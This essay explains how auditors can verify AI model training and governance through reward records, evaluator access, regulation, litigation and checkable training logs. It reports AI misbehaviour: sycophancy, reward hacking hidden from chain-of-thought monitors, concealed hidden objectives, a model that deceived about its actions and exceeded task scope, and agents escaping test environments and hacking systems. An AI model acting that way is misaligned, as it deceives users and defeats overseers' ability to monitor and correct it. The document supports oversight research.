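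According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), when the company chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The Model Spec's influence therefore depends on how much weight OpenAI gives the other considerations.

OpenAI wrote this account because the GPT-4o update it released on 25 April 2025 flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so an auditor who took the Model Spec as a description of the training would have expected the update to avoid this behaviour.

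The update had introduced an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the signals, but an invented example shows why an auditor would need them. Suppose the total reward is:

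R = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user-feedback score

A candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Training favours the candid answer when w is below one third and the flattering answer when w is above it. A developer could truthfully publish the same list of signals in both cases.

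Anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, but not the new reward signal, based on ratings, behind it. A change in the example answers might have had much the same effect. OpenAI's explanation is only a tentative statement. The company had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Confirming that the ratings were to blame would require repeating the training without them while keeping everything else the same, and OpenAI reports no such experiment.

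An auditor would also need to know exactly when any test from those days was run, because OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the earlier model version on Monday. OpenAI admitted that it had not said enough about the update in its release notes. The update was one of five major ones to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024.

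### Rewards that nobody intended

A developer can also reward or penalise something by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A model whose reasoning is penalised may learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts while still taking them.

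The measurements suggest that this is what happened. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes them from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking increased by 26%. At the start, 11.2% of the hacks happened without any mention in the reasoning. By the end the share was 36.4%. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

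1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. An auditor who saw only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating less. Google describes the run as small and not part of any production model, so the figures are not evidence about Gemini 4 Argon.

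Anthropic has disclosed a similar fault in models that people did use. The essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the disclosures. In training Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward function in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It was confined to operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

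Readers of the essay disagreed about whether this had any effect. One argued that the reward in such tasks depends on whether the model completed them, so its reasoning wouldn't affect the score. Another replied that a grading model would naturally mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if it was told to judge only completion. The grader's exact instructions would do much to settle this, but outsiders don't have them.

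An auditor with access to the training system could look for this kind of fault directly. The essay suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

Rarer faults require larger samples. A previous error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so checking 100 examples would reveal it at most about 1% of the time. The auditor would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. It makes sense to sample more heavily from the end of training, because that error was concentrated there and could still plausibly have affected behaviour. The essay also describes an automated check, in which a program changes only the reasoning in an episode and tests whether the score changes.

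### Looking for a hidden objective

Without the developer's records, an auditor can try to work backwards from the model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al.) describes a blind test of this approach that Anthropic ran in 2025. One team trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would score highly, including by exploiting their flaws. Four other teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

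The result strongly supports giving auditors more than API access, but it doesn't show how much the data and the weights each contributed, because the successful teams had both. The data were probably also more useful in the exercise than they would be in practice, because they included documents describing the reward models' supposed flaws. A team that searched the data could find much of the answer in writing, whereas few real training sets would describe an unwanted objective so explicitly.

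*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a repeatable test. The team trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing the model, and combined each with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right.

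The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised that to 58.0%. It used a second model to write varied scraps of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where the target's training not to confess had less effect. Anyone who has the open weights can easily do this, but many commercial APIs accept only chat messages. Access to the model's internal workings helped less. Tools that use this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught from documents and given the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

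How the team had taught the behaviour affected the results more than most of the tools did. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models taught from documents, but its gains were modest on models taught from example conversations. Those gains largely disappeared when the models were trained harder not to confess. This is discouraging for auditors, since commercial post-training relies heavily on example conversations.

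These success rates may not carry over to a real audit. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find. An auditor would also want to know how often the investigator reports a planted behaviour in an ordinary model, which the success rates don't measure. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might well do better.

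Even a correct guess would not identify a reward signal, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training on examples and documents, without reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research co-wrote it. Such measurements could eventually let an auditor trace a behaviour to its source, but only with data from the training run.

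### Who could approve or stop the release

People choose what training rewards and whether to release the resulting model. The auditor should answer five questions about the people who made those choices for the version, as of its release date.

| Question | Public sources | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who could approve or stop the release? | Safety framework; company charter | The power to advise may look like the power to stop |
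| Who appoints and pays them? | Charter and bylaws; filings by listed companies and non-profits | Bonus terms below the top executives |
| What revenue depended on it? | Financial filings; launch plans; investor statements | Figures for a division, not a version |
| What did the safety framework promise? | The framework in force on the release date | Later revisions replace the text |
| Did anyone record exceptions? | System card; release review; accounts of incidents | Silence may mean no exception or no record |

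Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The advisory group therefore can't stop a release by itself. An auditor should ask for the recommendation as well as the decision, because a release approved against advice can look the same from outside as one everybody supported.

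The GPT-4o update is a rare case in which the public learned of such a disagreement. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI launched the update, and later called this the wrong call. It wrote only that "we decided", so a reader can't tell who overruled the testers' doubts, or whether anyone wrote down the reasons at the time. The user trial was also weak evidence that the new reward signal was harmless, because the two measured much the same thing. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well in a test of whether users like it.

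Pay is harder to trace. Companies listed in the United States, such as Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, explain each year how they set top executives' pay, and US non-profits report what they pay their directors and senior officers. Neither kind of filing is likely to show whether the manager of a particular launch earned a bonus for meeting its date. To find that out, an auditor needs internal documents, usually obtained through a regulator, a court or the company's consent. The documents should also date from the period being audited, because the power to appoint can change hands, as it did when OpenAI restructured.

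Revenue figures in company accounts usually cover a whole division. Launch plans can be more informative about a single version, since they list the products that depended on it. The auditor can then ask how much the company earned from those products, and whether it had promised customers or investors a release date.

### Promises that change

A safety framework is useful to an auditor only if they read the version that applied at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had revised its framework to leave room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival laboratory had already released a similar one. Previously, the company had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The revised framework could therefore allow a release that the earlier one ruled out. Several experts praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing the revision, which at least lets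 outsiders compare the two versions.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again, and that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical. Anthropic had committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). An auditor of a Claude model from 2025 should apply the earlier commitment.

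Which models and uses a framework covers matters as much as its wording. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and EU law, applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A developer can comply with such a framework while its own staff use a model that never went through the full assessment. Omissions can also be informative. Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is meant to set out some of the company's highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment.

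### What a costly decision proves

A careful company and a careless one can both publish a good policy, so the policy does little to tell them apart. A decision that costs money is more informative, because a careless company is less likely to make it. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a developer's safety tests do or do not affect its releases. If they do, there is a 40% chance that the developer will cancel a release in a given year and cite the tests. If they don't, there is a 10% chance that it will do so anyway, perhaps for publicity. After such a cancellation, the probability that the tests matter rises from 50% to:

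0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how expensive the decision really was and on what else could explain it.

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's decision, confirmed on 28 September 2026, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

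In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained that it had used evaluations of deception more to track progress than to block launches. It then committed to treating deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. Sixteen months later, it held back a model partly for deception. That decision is better evidence that the commitment affected what OpenAI did than restating it would have been.

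The model was commercially important. OpenAI had planned to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But the loss was limited, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

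Releasing the model could also have been expensive. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident in which a model exceeded its instructions might have led to lawsuits or new regulation. A company that cared only about profit could have made the same choice, so the decision is better evidence that test results can influence a release at OpenAI than that the company puts safety above its commercial interests.

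Most of what the public knows about the case comes from OpenAI, through Jain's comments, and from a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. An auditor would want the two scores, the threshold, and proof that OpenAI set the threshold before it saw the scores. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the model came without those figures. The auditor would also want to know whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against release or the leadership had acted on its own, whether staff kept using the model, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to pass the same tests at the same threshold. If OpenAI lowered the threshold for the later model, the September decision would mean much less.

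Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. This matters to auditors because if the company alone runs the tests, sets the threshold and decides what to announce, outsiders hear about the releases it cancels but may not hear about those it approved despite a poor result. One cancelled release therefore can't establish how often the company made exceptions.

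Other costly decisions are easier to corroborate. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking abilities, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay. The administration may therefore hold a dated record of the decision. OpenAI has also accepted continuing computing overhead for safety monitoring, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at an extra 20% during development. Long after the announcement, an auditor with access to the company's computing records could check whether the monitoring still uses that much.

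## Obtaining records the developer does not publish

Developers usually keep reward settings, approval memos and lists of training files private. An outside auditor can try to obtain them through an agreement with the developer, a regulator's legal powers, a lawsuit or an employee who comes forward.

| Route | What it can yield | Who sees it | How long it takes | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
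| Agreement | Whatever the contract covers, sometimes including checkpoints and training data | A few people the developer has approved | Weeks to months | The developer |
| Regulator | Documents, explanations and access to the model | Officials and the experts they appoint | The regulator sets a deadline for each request | The regulator, under confidentiality rules |
| Court | Files, internal messages and testimony relevant to the claim | Lawyers and experts, then the public for anything unsealed | Often years | The judge, usually at a party's request |
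| Insider | Whatever that person could reach | Whoever the insider tells | Unpredictable | The insider and the recipient, within the law |

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access relevant to training and governance | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints; written statements about training; some interviews | Deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
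| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, subsets of the training data, computing records, records of decisions, wider interviews | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models' weights, the training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
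| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's systems; inspections at short notice by several teams | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

For questions about training, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor who asks whether a developer used posts from a patients' forum gets a signed statement from the developer. An AAL-2 auditor can look at some of the data and logs, but the result depends on how the sample was chosen. Suppose a developer made 200 training runs for a version and its predecessors, and five of them used the forum. If the auditor picks 20 runs at random, the chance of missing all five is:

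(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) ≈ 59%

The auditor can't make this calculation if the developer picks the 20 runs. An auditor should therefore ask for a complete list of runs before agreeing to examine a sample, and should choose the sample personally. A run missing from the list still can't appear in the sample, which is why Brundage and colleagues place detecting major undisclosed runs at AAL-3.

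The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now carry out such work. These co-authors know the practical obstacles well, but their employers also stand to gain if companies commission more audits.

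The access lists for the four levels include training logs but do not list reward signals separately. An auditor who needs the instructions given to a grading model, or the weights used to combine several scores, should name those records in the contract.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Two sets of agreements from late 2026 show what leading developers will accept. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to help assess training pipelines as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment,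 with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. But the agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* tells readers not to regard Transluce's access as employee-like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unmet.

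The subjects of the five arrangements differ enough to matter for anyone auditing how a version was made.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Is training data in scope? | Is reward design in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Not specifically named | Probably, under the pledge on training pipelines |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Yes, where relevant to that question | Yes, where training might reward such behaviour |
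| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of the model's attempts at tasks | Partly, through its effects on behaviour |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transcripts from training runs | Not named |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs from the model's internals | Not named | Not named |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to an audit of training. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. In its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI promises them selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to the training. One of their two planned reports will cover training incentives and address the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight.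 If Apollo can confirm or refute that claim for an identified version, the public will learn something about reward design that it could not learn from any system card.

Even so, none of the five arrangements is designed to establish where a version's pretraining data came from. The owner of a patients' forum could read every resulting report and still not know whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained on the forum's posts.

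When an assessor arrives also affects which records they can obtain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Similarly, an assessor who is present during a training run can save the grader's instructions as they stood that day, instead of depending after release on what the company kept.

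### Redaction, delay and payment

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of those categories. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars publication of any results about models used only inside OpenAI, although the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

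OpenAI's agreements also allow for delay. The principles it published in September ask assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but much less for a finding about where training data came from, which the company can't fix in a few weeks. An auditor negotiating terms could reasonably ask for separate deadlines for the two kinds of finding.

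Conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a reward signal gave extra credit for confident answers, Apollo will need to find the setting in a file or get OpenAI to confirm it. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen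 the relationships over time.

Slack messages would be valuable for answering the previous section's governance questions. A formal approval records who signed, but the messages sent beforehand may show who objected and what they were told.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, though both rely on computing resources the companies supply. Gyges argues that METR is still not independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, which lets readers discount its conclusions if they wish. The power to revoke access is harder to deal with, because an assessor that expects to lose its access may become cautious without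 being asked.

An assessment from November shows how much evidence redaction can remove. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

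METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. But they can't judge whether they would have drawn the same conclusions as METR, which describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations. Readers get METR's conclusions, which come from a better-informed and more independent source than Anthropic, but they don't get the records.

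### What a regulator can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation but does not require them to publish it. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, and how the developer selected and filtered it. It must also cover "what the model is designed to optimise for". An adequate description of this would have to include the reward signals, which the public training summary leaves out. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

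The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they comply, turns the list into a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Developers provide the items marked for authorities only when the authorities request them. Signatories commit to keeping the documentation, including superseded versions, for ten years after a model's release, which could help someone who audits the model years later.

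The European Commission acts through its AI Office, and four articles set out its main powers:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
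- Article 93 covers remedies. The Commission can require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as to refusals.

The 3% figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer about its data, so its answer is better evidence than the same sentence in a blog post. Incomplete answers are also punishable, which discourages omissions that an auditor would struggle to detect in a voluntary statement.

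The Commission sent its first information requests under these powers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after enforcement began. In October, Euronews reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after each had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These reports concern containment, so they are not evidence that the Commission is examining either company's training data. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before release.

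Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and nothing in Articles 91 to 93 gives a researcher or a forum's owner the right to read a developer's answers to the Commission. Outsiders can still help start an inquiry. A company that builds on a model can file a complaint against its developer, and the independent scientific panel that advises the AI Office can alert the office to systemic risk. Officials can tell more easily what to request when an allegation is precise, identifies the model version and includes test results.

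American state laws make more information public, but less of it is about training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, and publish and justify any material change to it within 30 days. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

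Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California exempts these reports from its public records law.

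SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose its training data or reward signals. But if a developer redacts a published framework or report, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. An auditor who can't see the original at least knows that it exists, and a litigant or the state's attorney general may be able to obtain it.

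New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian model. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Like California's law, it is a better source on how a company manages catastrophic risk than on how it trained a particular version.

### What lawsuits have uncovered

Copyright cases have revealed far more about training data than any disclosure law has. The information came out through discovery, the process in US courts by which the parties disclose documents to each other.

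A group of writers sued Meta in July 2023, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Eighteen months later, Judge Vince Chhabria refused Meta's broad request to keep parts of a filing sealed, because the company seemed to want to avoid bad publicity rather than protect sensitive business information. The unsealed papers showed that Meta had used LibGen, a large collection of pirated books. Staff had discussed their unease about downloading it, and one memo recorded that the AI team had approval to use it after escalation to "MZ", which the writers took to mean Mark Zuckerberg. Unlike a list of datasets, however complete, the memo was also evidence about governance, because it indicated how high in the company the decision went.

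The public learned much of the detail in *Bartz v. Anthropic* from Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025. According to the ruling, Anthropic downloaded the Books3 collection in early 2021, at least five million books from LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. It later bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The judge held that training on the books was fair use but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

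The ruling also shows that a company's possession of a file does not prove that it trained a particular model version on that file. Anthropic kept a central library and trained different models on different subsets of it. To show that a downloaded book was used to train Claude 3, for example, an auditor would need the list of files in that version's training set.

Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion in September 2025, which ended the search for evidence. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve them. Some records became public later, and in January 2026 the *Washington Post* reported on unsealed documents about the scanning programme, which Anthropic had called Project Panama. According to one document, the company did not want the work to be known.

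Lawyers usually examine the training data itself under much tighter rules. In a separate case brought by authors against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 that reviewers would inspect the data in a secured room, on a secured computer without internet access. Reviewers had to show identification, sign a log and leave recording devices outside. They could take notes but could not copy the data into them. The public received none of the data and could learn what the reviewers found only through court filings, parts of which might be sealed.

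The *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, searched OpenAI's data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 its lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that showed where the newspaper's articles had gone. The lawyers did not call the deletion deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested to the machine. Whoever was responsible, expert reviewers lost work because it was stored on equipment controlled by the company they were examining. An auditor working on such equipment should have a neutral party keep a daily backup.

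The process can also be slow. In January 2026, two years after the newspaper sued, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected, citing users' privacy. The conversations may show how often the models reproduced articles, but they are outputs, so an auditor can learn little from them about what else went into training.

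The copyright cases have produced many records about books and news but very few about reward signals, because the claims did not depend on them. A lawsuit over harm caused by a flattering chatbot would give lawyers a reason to request records about reward signals.

### What insiders can provide

An employee may know that a dataset is missing from a published list, or that a manager overruled an objection, before any outsider knows to ask about it. The law protects some employees who disclose such information, but only for certain disclosures to certain recipients.

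SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 53 probably would not protect an engineer who disclosed that the company had secretly trained on a patients' forum. California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer if they reasonably believed the company had broken the law and reported it to a government agency.

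The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. They cover disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger.

Contracts can silence people whom these laws do not cover. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, a practice it then dropped. Under US federal trade secrets law, a person can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This protection does not cover disclosures to an outside auditor or a journalist, so if an insider approaches an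 auditor, the auditor should suggest that the insider speak to a lawyer before sharing any documents.

Evidence from insiders needs the same checks as any other evidence. A dated file that names a training run is a record, which is stronger evidence than a statement about what a colleague once mentioned. Employees tend to see only one part of the process. Someone who prepared a dataset may not know that another team removed it before the final run, and someone who left in March can't know what went into a version released in September.

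### Trade secrets, security and partial access

Developers object that wider access would give away valuable knowledge. The mix of training data and the design of the reward signals are among the things rivals would most like to copy, and Anthropic lists training information among the material it can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. The objection is stronger for reward design and exact data proportions than for the names of scraped websites, whose owners may already know about the scraping from their server logs.

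Security is a more serious concern, because each additional person with access is another target for attackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models. In May, they probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor holding a leading developer's weights or training code would be a far more attractive target.

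Both objections are good reasons to control how an auditor sees the records but weaker reasons to refuse access, since companies already show sensitive files to financial auditors and potential buyers. In the authors' case against OpenAI, the parties allowed lawyers to search the data but not take a copy away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise files that are too sensitive to share directly. If an AI system wrote the summaries, the auditor would have to verify that system too, particularly if the developer had built it.

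Auditors can also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Access can grow in stages. Transluce and OpenAI are starting with a six-week pilot covering a few models, and intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders can then check whether access is growing, instead of relying on a company's assurance that it "expects to deepen" a relationship.

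Redaction is harder to get right, because the details that would help a rival are often the same ones a reader needs to check a conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. She writes that the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control is young and that companies rarely make structured claims an auditor could simply verify. Her argument is strongest for broad judgments about risk, where experts given the same evidence may disagree. It applies less to a narrow question, such as whether a named dataset appears in the file list for a particular version. An auditor can publish a yes or no answer and the method behind it, and leave the rest of the list confidential.

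## Checking a training run from its records

An auditor who obtains a developer's training logs still has to check whether they are accurate. An engineer could write a log after training, or delete the lines that mention a particular dataset, and a reader might never notice. A developer can keep records that someone else can test, but only if it starts keeping them before training begins.

Training is a long series of small updates. Each update takes the current weights, the optimiser state (running averages that help decide how far to move each weight) and a batch of data, and produces new weights and a new optimiser state:

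(new weights, new state) = f(old weights, old state, batch)

Because f is a program, anyone who has its inputs can run it again and compare the results. A developer can therefore make a run checkable in four steps:

1. Before training, it hashes the data, the code and the starting weights, and gives the hashes to someone outside its control.
2. During training, it logs which batch each update used and hashes the weights before and after.
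3. Once it has handed over the log, or a hash of it, someone picks at random which updates to check.
4. A verifier obtains the inputs to those updates, checks them against the hashes, reruns the updates and compares the results.

The developer has to commit to its checkpoints before learning which updates will be checked, because otherwise it could compute only those updates honestly. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) draws the sample using a number that does not exist when the developer commits, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. It also keeps the commitment short with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. A verifier can later check any single checkpoint against that hash.

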